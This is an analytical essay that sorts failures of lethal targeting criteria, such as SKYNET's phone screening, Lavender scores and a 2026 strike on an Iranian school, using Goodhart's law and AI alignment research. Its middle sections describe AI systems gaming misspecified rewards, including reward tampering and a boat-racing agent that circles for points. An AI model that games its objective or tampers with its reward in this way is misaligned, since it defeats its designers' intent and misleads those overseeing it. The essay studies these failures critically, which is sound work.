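# How lethal targeting criteria fail, sorted by Goodhart effects and specification gaming

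## Signs that stand in for a lawful target

The law of armed conflict allows armed forces to attack only fighters and military objects. But the people who choose targets can seldom observe directly whether a man is a fighter or a building is a barracks. They rely instead on signs such as a phone's location, a daily routine, a database entry or a score from a computer program.

A sign of this kind is a proxy, something observable that stands in for a goal. Economists have long known that proxies tend to become less reliable once people use them to guide decisions, a pattern called Goodhart's law. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their designers intend, have split that law into several effects. Their categories can help sort the military failures, from Vietnam to the Iran war of 2026, though they don't always fit well.

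### What the law requires

The basic rule is distinction, which Dinstein's *Distinction and Loss of Civilian Protection in International Armed Conflicts* quotes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions: the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against the military ones. An attacker may strike members of a state's armed forces, other than medics and chaplains, unless they have surrendered or can no longer fight. It may not strike civilians, but most of the trouble comes from the one exception, which is that a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection for as long as he does so.

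The treaties do not define taking a "direct part" in hostilities. Between 2003 and 2008 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which states have charged with promoting this area of law, held five meetings of legal experts on what the phrase covers. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) sets out the ICRC's conclusions, which are not binding and which not all the experts shared. An act counts only if it meets all three of the guidance's conditions. It must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects. The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a military operation of which the act is an integral part. The act must also be meant to help one side at the expense of the other, so a bank robbery in a war zone does not qualify.

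The ICRC's *Direct participation in hostilities*, a plain-language summary, shows how small the difference can be between civilians who take a direct part in hostilities and those who do not. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front almost certainly takes a direct part, but one who drives it from a factory to a distant port does not. The enemy may attack the second driver's truck but may not target him separately.

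Insurgents belong to no state's army but fight continuously, so they need a separate category. Melzer counts a person as a member of an organised armed group if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves direct participation in hostilities. The enemy may attack such a person at any time while the role lasts, even when he is not fighting. People who recruit for the group, finance it or make its propaganda remain civilians unless their role also includes direct participation in hostilities.

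If there is doubt, the attacker must presume that the person is protected. It is less clear how much doubt triggers this presumption. Melzer asks for as much certainty as an attacker can reasonably achieve, given the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm that a mistake would do, rather than the strict standard of a criminal court. The United States, which has not ratified Additional Protocol I, disputed the presumption itself for years. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision – A Commentary on the Amendments*, the 2015 edition of the US Law of War Manual asserted that customary law contained no such presumption. *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Nasu and Watts, 2023) quotes a reason for the old position, a concern that a presumption would probably increase the risk to civilians.

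The 2023 edition adopted the presumption but attached no "fixed standard of evidence or proof" to it. Commanders must believe honestly and in good faith that the target is a military one, and they may not attack on "mere speculation". Corn objects in *What's In a Presumption?* (2023) that a presumption is worth little unless someone specifies how much information is needed to overcome it. A commander can honestly hold a belief that no reasonable commander would have held. Corn has tried to define the amount of information needed, and others have replied that "reasonable" is as clear as the law can get.

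### Why a sensor cannot settle the question

Most of this standard concerns a person's role, his purpose and the timing of his actions, none of which a camera registers. Melzer describes an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and passes targeting intelligence to an attacking air force by radio or mobile phone. He would probably count as taking a direct part in hostilities. If he used a phone while a man at the next table was phoning his brother, a sensor overhead would pick up two men and two phones. The men differ in what they are saying and why, and even intercepting both calls would help only if somebody understood them correctly.

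Timing makes lawful targets harder to identify, because a civilian regains protection when his hostile act ends. Melzer argues that even repeated participation does not allow a reliable prediction of what he will do next. A file on his past behaviour therefore does not show whether he is a lawful target now, unless it is good enough to show a lasting role in an armed group. That role is hard to establish because armed groups rarely issue uniforms or identity cards, and some of their members farm by day and fight by night.

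*Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (Dorsey and Moffett, 2026) gives the legal test for whether a building is a military objective. The building must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Both conditions depend on what people are doing inside, which can change while the building looks the same from above.

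Forces may lawfully rely on signs of a combat function, and Melzer expects them to. These signs may include a uniform, certain weapons, or a record of repeatedly fighting for the same group. But he requires the criteria to reliably separate fighters from everyone else. He rules out basing membership on "abstract affiliation, family ties, or other criteria prone to error, arbitrariness or abuse", which is a problem for any method that relies heavily on who phones whom. Whether a particular criterion is reliable enough is partly an empirical question, so a lawyer cannot answer it from the treaty text alone.

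### From names to scores

Over about two decades, American and Israeli practice has moved towards signs that are less and less tied to a known individual. In strikes on named people, the target was chosen by identity, as when the United States killed Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, in August 2009. In signature strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, the United States did not know the names of the people it attacked, and chose them because their behaviour fitted a pattern that analysts associated with militants. Target-generation systems are software that searches large amounts of surveillance data and nominates people or places for attack, as the Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender have done in Gaza.

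The stages overlap. The United States was still killing named leaders in 2016, and looking for a named man often means looking for his phone, which is a proxy too. The ambition to speed up targeting with computers dates back to at least 1969, when General William Westmoreland, then the US Army's chief of staff, predicted that data links and computers would let forces locate, track and target an enemy almost instantaneously (quoted in Suchman, 2025, *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*).

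Analysts used to start with a name and gather evidence about one person, whereas a target-generation system starts with a population and passes only part of it on to the analyst. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April that envisions a further step, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine describes current practice as human-initiated. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

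### A criterion and a ranking

An invented case will help to keep two things apart. A patrol works in a valley where an armed group posts lookouts, who report passing convoys by radio. The patrol cannot tell a lookout from a shepherd by his face, so its commander orders it to stop men carrying radios. Headquarters runs a dozen such patrols and cannot follow any of them around. Each month it ranks them by the number of men they have stopped. (Stopping a man is a good deal milder than killing him, but the logic carries over.)

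The order and the ranking both rely on proxies. Under the order, the patrol chooses whom to stop by whether they carry a radio, a proxy for being a lookout. This is a targeting criterion, and its goal is to act only against lawful targets. The ranking is based on the number of men each patrol stops, a proxy for convoys getting through safely. This is a performance measure, and its goal is a military effect.

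The criterion and the ranking can fail independently. If phone coverage in the valley is poor and half the shepherds carry radios to talk to one another, the patrol will stop many shepherds even if headquarters keeps no ranking. If only lookouts carry radios, the criterion is right every time, but a patrol that wants to climb the ranking can stop the same three lookouts on the road every morning, let them go, and never walk up to the far ridge where a fourth is watching the convoys. Its count of correct stops rises, but the convoys are no safer.

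The ranking can also change how patrols apply the criterion. A patrol near the bottom of the table has a reason to count a mobile phone as a radio, and then a bulge under a coat, even though the order hasn't changed. To an outsider, this looks the same as the valley where shepherds carry radios, because in both cases the patrol stops many innocent men. But the shepherd case calls for a better sign, while this one calls for a change in what headquarters rewards.

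Real forces use both kinds of proxy. American commanders in Vietnam counted enemy dead as a measure of progress. Dorsey and Moffett report that in 2026 US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour for the war in Iran. That figure is a performance measure that counts only output, so it would be the same whether all of the targets were lawful or none were.

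### Accurate weapons and wrong aim points

Claims about "precision" in war conflate two questions. Suchman distinguishes whether a weapon, once launched, reaches its target from whether that target was validly identified. She complains that military language and the reporting that follows it almost always mean the first, and she credits Grégoire Chamayou's *A Theory of the Drone* with making the same point a decade earlier. Dorsey and Moffett define a strike as technically precise if it hits what the attacker intended to hit. Better guidance makes a missile more likely to hit its aim point, even when that aim point is a mistake.

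On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound.

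Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg investigation, traces the error to an uncorrected record. The main US targeting database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images showed walls separating the school from the military area by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted structures the following year. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a separate system, and the main entry was not updated.

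The attacks then moved too fast for anyone to check again. More than 1,000 Iranian targets came under fire in the first 24 hours of the American and Israeli campaign, and officials told reporters that the pace had shortened the time for finalising targets. Some staff at Central Command also seem to have expected the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs, to catch outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

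The account comes from unnamed officials. The Pentagon has not released its report, and as of September 2026 the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. If the officials are right, the missiles worked properly, and the proxy that failed was a database entry that had been out of date for years.

### Threshold, base rate and share correct

Three statistical terms make it easier to say how good a sign is, and the patrol can illustrate all of them.

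The threshold is the score or amount of evidence above which a force treats someone as a target. A force that targets anyone carrying a radio has set a low threshold. If it also requires the person to be on a hilltop with a convoy passing below, it will spare more shepherds but also miss more lookouts. Where software gives each person a score, as Lavender did on a scale from 1 to 100, the threshold is a number that the force has to choose, because the law doesn't set one.

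The base rate is the share of true targets in the population that the force screens, such as the share of men in the valley who are lookouts. It is often small, and the force will rarely know it exactly.

The share correct is the fraction of true targets among those the criterion picks out. For the patrol, it is the fraction of the men stopped who were lookouts. Statisticians call this precision, which can be confusing here because a force could land every missile within a metre of its aim point and still have a share correct of zero. It is also hard to measure after an air strike, because someone has to go and find out who died. Suchman cites the journalist Azmat Khan, who examined more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian deaths from air strikes between 2014 and 2018 and found, among other failings, a failure to investigate on the ground.

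The share of stopped men who are lookouts depends on the base rate of lookouts as well as on the sign. If the patrol gets the same order in a town where ordinary people carry radios about as often as the shepherds did but lookouts are much rarer, the radio will be as good a sign as before. The patrol will still stop more innocent men for every lookout it catches, because there are more innocent men for each lookout.

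## The four Goodhart effects and the kinds of reward misspecification

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The remark does not explain the collapse. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) proposed four reasons for it, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) set them out more formally. Distinguishing them matters because their remedies differ. For example, a better sensor reduces noise but does little about an enemy who has learned what it detects.

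### A targeting list as a threshold

Manheim and Garrabrant use "regulator" to mean anyone who tries to steer a system. Each possible state s of the system has a true value to the regulator, G(s), which is the goal. The regulator lacks the information to act on G(s) directly, so it uses a proxy, M(s). It picks a threshold c and permits only the states whose proxy value reaches it, which is the set {s : M(s) ≥ c}. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy collapse.

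Let s be a man in the valley where the patrol works, let G(s) be 1 if he is a lookout and 0 if he isn't, and let M(s) be how strongly the signs suggest he is one. The targeting list is every man whose M(s) meets a threshold c, whether M comes from a soldier's checklist or from software.

The match is imperfect because Manheim and Garrabrant let G take any value, whereas a man either is a lawful target or is not. This changes some of the mathematical results below. Performance measures also fit the form less well than lists do. When headquarters ranks its patrols, it is not just picking from a fixed population, because the patrols can change what they do to raise M.

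### Effects that need only selection

The simplest model of a regressional effect is M = G + noise, where the noise is random and follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). A man with a very high score probably has a high G, but he has probably also had a large dose of noise in his favour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the gap. If the goal is normally distributed too, and the noise averages zero, then among candidates who score m the average value of the goal is

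average G + (m − average G) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If goal and noise vary equally, the fraction is one half, and a candidate who scores ten points above average is really only about five points better than average.

Garrabrant's example is basketball. Height helps, but he puts the best player at only 6 feet 3 inches, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. He regards this as the mildest of the four effects and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever proxy and goal are not exactly the same. The highest score is still the best bet, provided nobody takes it at face value. A second proxy helps, if its errors are independent of the first one's, because the regulator can select on one and use the other to estimate how good the selection really is. (One can object that noise which was there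 all along is not a Goodhart effect, since nothing has collapsed.)

In an extremal effect, selection pushes into a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did where people observed the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In model insufficiency the relationship itself is the same everywhere, but the regulator has learned a simplified version of it, as when someone fits a straight line to a short stretch of a curve. They write this as M = G(s) + G′(s), where G′ can be read as the error from simplifying, small in the original region and larger outside it. In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs beyond some point a:

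G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a.

Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The damage at its highest readings is therefore greater than the pattern at lower readings would suggest.

The same could happen to the patrol. Suppose it has observed men who make up to ten radio calls a day and learned that those who call more are more likely to be lookouts. It then looks for the heaviest caller in the valley and finds a man who makes two hundred calls a day because he dispatches the buses. This is a change of regime, because a different process generates his calls.

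A force can also reach unfamiliar conditions without selecting extreme scores, by taking a criterion that worked in one country and using it in another. Manheim and Garrabrant note that statisticians know a form of the extremal effect as out-of-sample prediction, which describes this case reasonably well. Calling the case extremal stretches the term a little, though, because an order moved the criterion to the new country, rather than selection pressure.

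### Effects that need an intervention or another agent

Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, so a force could suffer both with a target list it never used. A causal effect occurs only when the regulator changes something in the world. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an energy planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. The planner may have understood the original relationship perfectly, but building the windmills changed it.

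They give three general cases, and the valley can supply an illustration of each.

- **Shared cause.** The regulator intervenes on something that produces both the proxy and the goal. If the armed group's presence in a village brings both radios and lookouts, and the army drives the group out, the radios that remain belong to shepherds. They no longer indicate anything about lookouts.
- **Intermediary.** The regulator intervenes on a link in the chain between goal and proxy. Lookouts acquire radios for their work, and so the patrol sees them carrying radios. If the army hands a radio to every household so that villagers can report attacks, carrying one stops depending on a man's role.
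- **Metric manipulation.** The regulator sets the proxy itself and touches nothing else. If headquarters reclassifies every man whom its patrols have stopped as a confirmed lookout, the recorded share correct rises to 100 percent, and the valley is as it was.

Garrabrant's test for a causal effect is whether it goes away when the regulator only picks out cases where the proxy is already high, instead of making it high. A mistaken belief about causes therefore does not by itself produce a causal effect. If the patrol overlooks the shepherds and thinks that only lookouts have reason to carry radios, its mistake adds noise to the sign and worsens the regressional effect.

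Machine-learning researchers study a phenomenon closely related to the causal effect, called performativity, in which a system's outputs change the data it later receives. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) give the example of recommendation systems, whose suggestions change what users do over time, but they consider the research too preliminary to build on and leave it out of their argument.

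Adversarial effects require a second agent with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant divide them by whether the regulator gives that agent an incentive. In adversarial misalignment, the regulator gives none, but the agent knows which proxy the regulator will select on and acts first. In their simplest model, the regulator's proxy is its goal plus some other component, M = G + X, and the agent favours states in which X is high and its own goal is well served. When the regulator selects for high M, it also selects for high X, which serves the agent's goal. If carrying a radio is a targeting criterion, an armed group might give radios to shepherds to waste patrols' time, or a villager with a grudge might hide one in his neighbour's saddlebag to make him a target.

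In cobra effects the regulator rewards the agent for a proxy, so the agent pursues the proxy alongside its original goal. Because it still has that goal, it takes the easiest route to the reward. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and that people bred cobras to collect it. In the normal version the agent finds a cause of the proxy that the regulator had overlooked, such as breeding snakes or, for a patrol near the bottom of the ranking, stopping the same three lookouts every morning. In the non-causal version the agent only selects cases that score well on the proxy. For example, a patrol might spend all its time in the one market where radios are common.

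Garrabrant thinks adversarial effects are the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. The best defence he offers against an ordinary opponent is to keep the proxy secret, and he admits the theory of the problem is poorly developed.

### Ways to get an objective wrong

Alignment researchers have a second vocabulary, which starts from the objective that designers give a learning system. Much of it concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually does more of whatever earns reward. If the reward differs from what the designers want, they have misspecified it.

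*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts such mistakes into three kinds, with examples from road traffic. In misweighting, the designer includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong importance, such as counting carbon emissions too lightly relative to commuting time. In an ontological error, the designer uses the wrong quantity to capture a concept, such as measuring congestion by average speed instead of commuting time. In an error of scope, the designer measures the right thing over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto side streets.

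They then built nine flawed rewards across four simulations (traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game) and trained programs of increasing size on them. With five of the nine, the true reward fell as the programs became more capable, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, the flawed reward measured average speed instead of commuting time. Smaller programs let cars merge onto a highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the merging cars, so traffic already on the highway moved faster but the commuters on the ramp never arrived.

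The true reward fell in one of the four misweighted cases, three of the four ontological cases and the only scope case. Nine hand-made examples are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a proxy that looks sound under weak optimisation can fail badly under strong optimisation. In most of the cases, the proxy and true reward were strongly correlated.

The traffic program did what its reward specified. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that meets the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their examples include a student who copies a classmate's homework and a trained agent in a boat-racing game that circles to hit the same targets instead of finishing the course. They attribute such behaviour to a flawed specification rather than a fault in the learning algorithm. They concede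 that gaming and welcome ingenuity lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to separate them. A more extreme problem is reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the mechanism that delivers the reward.

*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2019) proposes a way to relate these terms to the four effects. It splits the route from a designer's wishes to a working system into stages and matches the gap between each pair of stages to an effect.

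| Gap | Problem | Goodhart effect |
|---|---|---|
| Between what the designer wants and the best proxy that the chosen formal language can express | Choice of model | Regressional |
| Between that best proxy and the objective as the designer wrote it | Specification gaming and side effects | Extremal |
| Between the written objective and the code that runs | Tampering | Causal |

In the boat race, following the course is a peak of the reward, so the designer sees nothing wrong. Going in circles is a higher peak, far from the behaviour the designer intended. Krakovna and Kumar classify this as a change of regime. With side effects, the intended behaviour earns the maximum reward, but so do many other behaviours, because the objective leaves something out. If the objective doesn't mention vases, for example, the agent loses no reward by breaking one, which Krakovna and Kumar classify as model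 insufficiency. In tampering, the agent raises its reward in a way that bypasses the goal, as in metric manipulation.

Krakovna and Kumar are unsure of two parts of the scheme. A poor choice of model could also produce extremal effects, which would blur the line between the table's first two rows. They also could not place adversarial effects, because an adversary can exploit any gap. Krakovna later wrote that she still endorsed the mapping, but that the limited response to it had persuaded her that connecting different maps of safety problems was less valuable than she had thought.

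The omission of adversarial effects matters a good deal for armed forces. The boat has no purpose apart from its reward, so its circling counts as extremal. A patrol that games its ranking looks much the same from outside, but it has other purposes, such as getting home alive, and Manheim and Garrabrant would call its behaviour a cobra effect. A single case can be both specification gaming and one of the four effects, because "specification gaming" describes how someone reached a bad result, by searching for whatever satisfies the letter of an objective, and the four effects describe how the proxy diverged from the goal.

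### What researchers have measured

Most of the measurements come from training chatbots. Asking people to judge every answer is slow and expensive, so developers use a proxy for human preference. They train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as the pushing gets harder. They could not afford to consult people throughout, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them, and its score counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. One of their two methods was best-of-n, in which the chatbot writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. This is pure selection, as a targeting list is. The true score first rose and then fell, following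 the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the chatbot's ordinary output (it is the square root of a statistical distance called the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone, although the proxy score looks better than ever. They found this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the other method, the score also rose and fell, along a slightly different curve.

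Gao and colleagues also sorted their results by the four effects. Simple regressional effects can shrink the benefit of selection, but under the formula for normal noise they can never lower the true score, so something else must have caused the fall. Gao and colleagues think the cause was mainly extremal, because the proxy had to score answers unlike those it was trained on. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The researchers expected causal effects to look like regressional ones in their data. They did not expect to see adversarial effects, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

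The experiments are old for this field, but a 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

### When stricter selection makes things worse

A force that sees too many mistakes on its list is likely to consider raising the threshold. Mathematical work since 2024 shows that whether this helps depends on how often very large errors occur. Errors are light-tailed if extreme values are extremely rare, as in a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if extreme values are uncommon but recur, as with the sizes of fortunes or earthquakes.

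*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about a regulator who accepts everything above a threshold and raises the threshold without limit. Both assume that the error is independent of the goal. If the error is heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than the goal, the average value of the goal among the accepted cases falls back to what it would have been with no selection. If the error is light-tailed and the goal has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

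Being a lookout has an upper limit, because a man either is one or isn't, but the contrast still holds. Suppose one man in a hundred is a lookout. A man's score is 1 if he is a lookout and 0 if not, plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the heavy-tailed case, let the chance of an error larger than x be (1 + 1.73x)⁻³, which gives the same standard deviation.

| Threshold | Share correct with light-tailed (normal) error | Share correct with heavy-tailed error |
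|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 17% |
| 2 | 88% | 4% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 1.3% |

At the lowest threshold, the two signs give almost the same results. Doubling the threshold makes the first sign much more accurate and the second much less so. With heavy-tailed error, nearly everyone who scores above 10 does so because of an extreme error, and a real lookout's one-point advantage hardly matters. The share correct falls towards the base rate of 1 percent. Noise is therefore the mildest of the problems only when the error is not heavy-tailed.

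A real targeting score is hard to assign to a column. A score with a ceiling, like Lavender's, strictly has no tail, but Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded error as heavy-tailed in practice if it takes large enough values. When they tested two reward models for chatbots, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, but they warn that the errors in such models are probably not independent of the goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask how selective one can safely be when using a proxy. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm, which they detect from a negative correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates. They offer a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top half can be counterproductive.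 At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Selection can be far stricter when errors are normally distributed. By their formula, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 would then remain useful down to roughly the top one in fifty billion.

These figures suggest that a fairly high overall correlation is poor evidence that a list is accurate when it picks out a tiny fraction of a population. They cannot establish whether any particular list is accurate, because they depend on the assumed error and use a goal that comes in degrees.

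El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm that changes its user's preferences. The measure used to choose the algorithm underestimates how addictive its recommendations are. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the best measured score, 61,099, had a true value of only 986, while the best true value of any setting was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling, which seems right for a toy model with hand-picked numbers.

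All these theorems except a worst-case one assume that the error is independent of the goal. That is doubtful for people. A shepherd, for example, spends his days on hilltops because of his innocent occupation, and this inflates his score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. They find that dependence changes little if goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. The proxy becomes less and less informative among the top candidates, but the goal keeps improving, which they call benign. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors go with low values of the goal, and selecting hard enough drives the goal to its minimum. They reserve "strong" for that outcome, a stricter use of the word than in the 2024 paper. Surprisingly, a lighter tail made the goal fall faster in this example, so how error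 and goal are linked can matter as much as how heavy the tail is.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that optimises a fixed proxy for outcomes will do catastrophically badly. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe and an agent with the right limit on its capability does well. The proof concerns agents that can bring about almost any outcome, and no targeting process resembles such an agent. However, performance rises and then falls as capability increases, like the curve that Gao and colleagues measured.

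*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) returns to the chatbot experiment and varies the amount of preference data from 600 comparisons to 300,000. A large reward model again stood in for the humans, this time with 70 billion parameters. The best achievable true score grew very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the gain would mean raising that number to about its fourth power. The formula fitted well, although with the smallest proxy it could not be distinguished from a plain logarithm. The paper recommends choosing how hard to optimise based on the amount of data, since going further risks over-optimising the proxy. For a targeting list, the equivalent of the amount of data would be the number of past cases in which someone established who the target really was.

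Nobody has found a general way to predict where the peak will occur. Maier and colleagues argue that it can't be located in advance because that would require a mathematical description of the gap between proxy and goal, which we don't have. Their claim rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and it doesn't rule out finding the peak by trial and error. That approach is tolerable with chatbots but much less so when each trial is an air strike.

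### Questions for sorting a case

Five questions help to sort a military failure. More than one can have the answer yes, because the effects often occur together.

The effect is regressional if the error existed before anyone acted on the sign, for example if half the shepherds already carried radios on the day of the commander's order. To find out, someone has to check the sign against people whose role is known from another source, in the place where the sign will be used.

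The effect is extremal when a sign is used in a population where nobody has checked it. That population may be in another country or at the far end of the scale, as with the bus dispatcher. The sign's earlier success does not justify relying on it there. An investigator would want to know where the criterion came from and whether anyone tested it again after it was applied to the new population.

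An investigator can check whether the force's own act changed the link between sign and target by comparing the sign's accuracy before and after the act. Under Garrabrant's test, if the list would have stayed accurate had nobody used it, something that happened after the force began to act must have made it inaccurate. The army's free radios and a change in how headquarters counts are both examples.

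Adversarial and cobra effects both involve a response by another agent. An armed group that plants radios on shepherds produces an adversarial effect, and a patrol that pads its count to improve its ranking produces a cobra effect. Adversarial and causal effects can be hard to tell apart. Villagers who buy radios to warn one another of raids are responding to the force, but they are not exploiting its criterion, so they fit better under causal effects. Military records seldom include what such people knew or wanted.

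Was anything searching for a loophole? This question can apply alongside any of the other four, because it concerns conduct rather than the link between sign and target. Searching means having alternatives and preferring whichever scores best. A patrol that tries several ways of raising its count is searching, and so was the traffic program. A sergeant who stops the army's own interpreter, because the interpreter carries a radio and the order mentions no exceptions, is executing the order literally, without searching. A more carefully worded order would probably correct the sergeant's mistake, but the patrol would start looking for gaps in the new wording.

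## Regressional effects of noisy signs and rare targets

A sign can mislead a force even when nobody is manipulating it. Suppose a valley holds 10 lookouts and 5,000 shepherds, and nine in ten lookouts carry radios but only one in a hundred shepherds does. A patrol that stops every man with a radio will stop 9 lookouts and 50 shepherds, so about 85 percent of the men it stops are innocent. This happens because there are far more shepherds than lookouts, even though a lookout is much more likely to carry a radio.

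Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the share correct for any such sign:

share correct = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate (the share of true targets that the sign flags) and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of everyone else that it flags). People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of flagged people who are innocent. In the valley the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, but 85 percent of those flagged are innocent. The regressional effect takes this form when a man either is a target or isn't.

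### SKYNET and 55 million phones

The best-documented example is SKYNET, a program of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) published the slides from a presentation that NSA analysts gave on the program in June 2012. The analysts wanted to find couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They screened about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers) that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. For each one, they had 80 measurements of how its user travelled and used the phone. They ignored whether a selector had been in contact with a known courier, because they were looking for strangers who behaved like couriers.

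The analysts had seven known courier phones. They held out one at a time, trained the program on the other six, and tested whether it could find the missing phone among 100,000 random Pakistani selectors, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. When set to catch half of the couriers, a simple detector that measured how closely each selector resembled the average courier also flagged 20 percent of the random selectors. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, cut that false-alarm rate to 0.18 percent. The analysts then added selectors from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", keeping only those with "interesting" travel patterns, and the rate fell to 0.008 percent.

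An error rate of 0.18 percent across 55 million selectors means about 99,000 are wrongly flagged. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gives the same figure. At 0.008 percent, the number is about 4,400. Calculating the share of flagged selectors that belong to real couriers also requires the number of real couriers, which the slides do not give. The table therefore tries three values for that number and assumes that half of the couriers are caught in each case.

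| Courier phones among the 55 million (assumed) | Courier phones flagged | Share correct at 0.18% false alarms | Share correct at 0.008% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |

Even with 1,000 couriers and the better version of the program, nine out of ten flags would be wrong. A flag is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds that a phone belongs to a courier by 6,250 (the detection rate of 0.5 divided by the false-alarm rate of 0.00008). But the odds start at about 1 to 55,000, so they rise only to about 1 to 9. Half the flags would be right only if there were about 8,800 courier phones.

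The error rates are rough estimates. If the program had found four of the seven known phones, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 18 to 90 percent. A false-alarm rate of 0.008 percent means 8 of the 100,000 selectors tested, and the 95 percent confidence interval for that count corresponds to about 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms across all 55 million. The assumption that no random selector belonged to a courier adds little error by comparison, because even if the whole set contained 1,000 courier phones, fewer than two would be expected in the sample.

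The extra training data is harder to judge. The analysts chose it partly by travel pattern, so it may have included people who travelled like couriers but weren't. Adding the data slightly worsened the result on another of their measures, which was based on how high the program ranked the right selectors.

The analysts had some evidence from outside the test. Of the 100 top-scoring selectors, 6 were already "tasked", meaning the agency had chosen them for surveillance, compared with 0.13 expected by chance. Of the top 500, 21 were tasked, compared with an expected 0.64. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track, and the scores were clearly far from random. But the agency tasks a phone because it suspects the user, so the overlap measures agreement with earlier suspicions. The analysts couldn't tell from it how many of the 6 were couriers, and nothing is known about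 the other 94.

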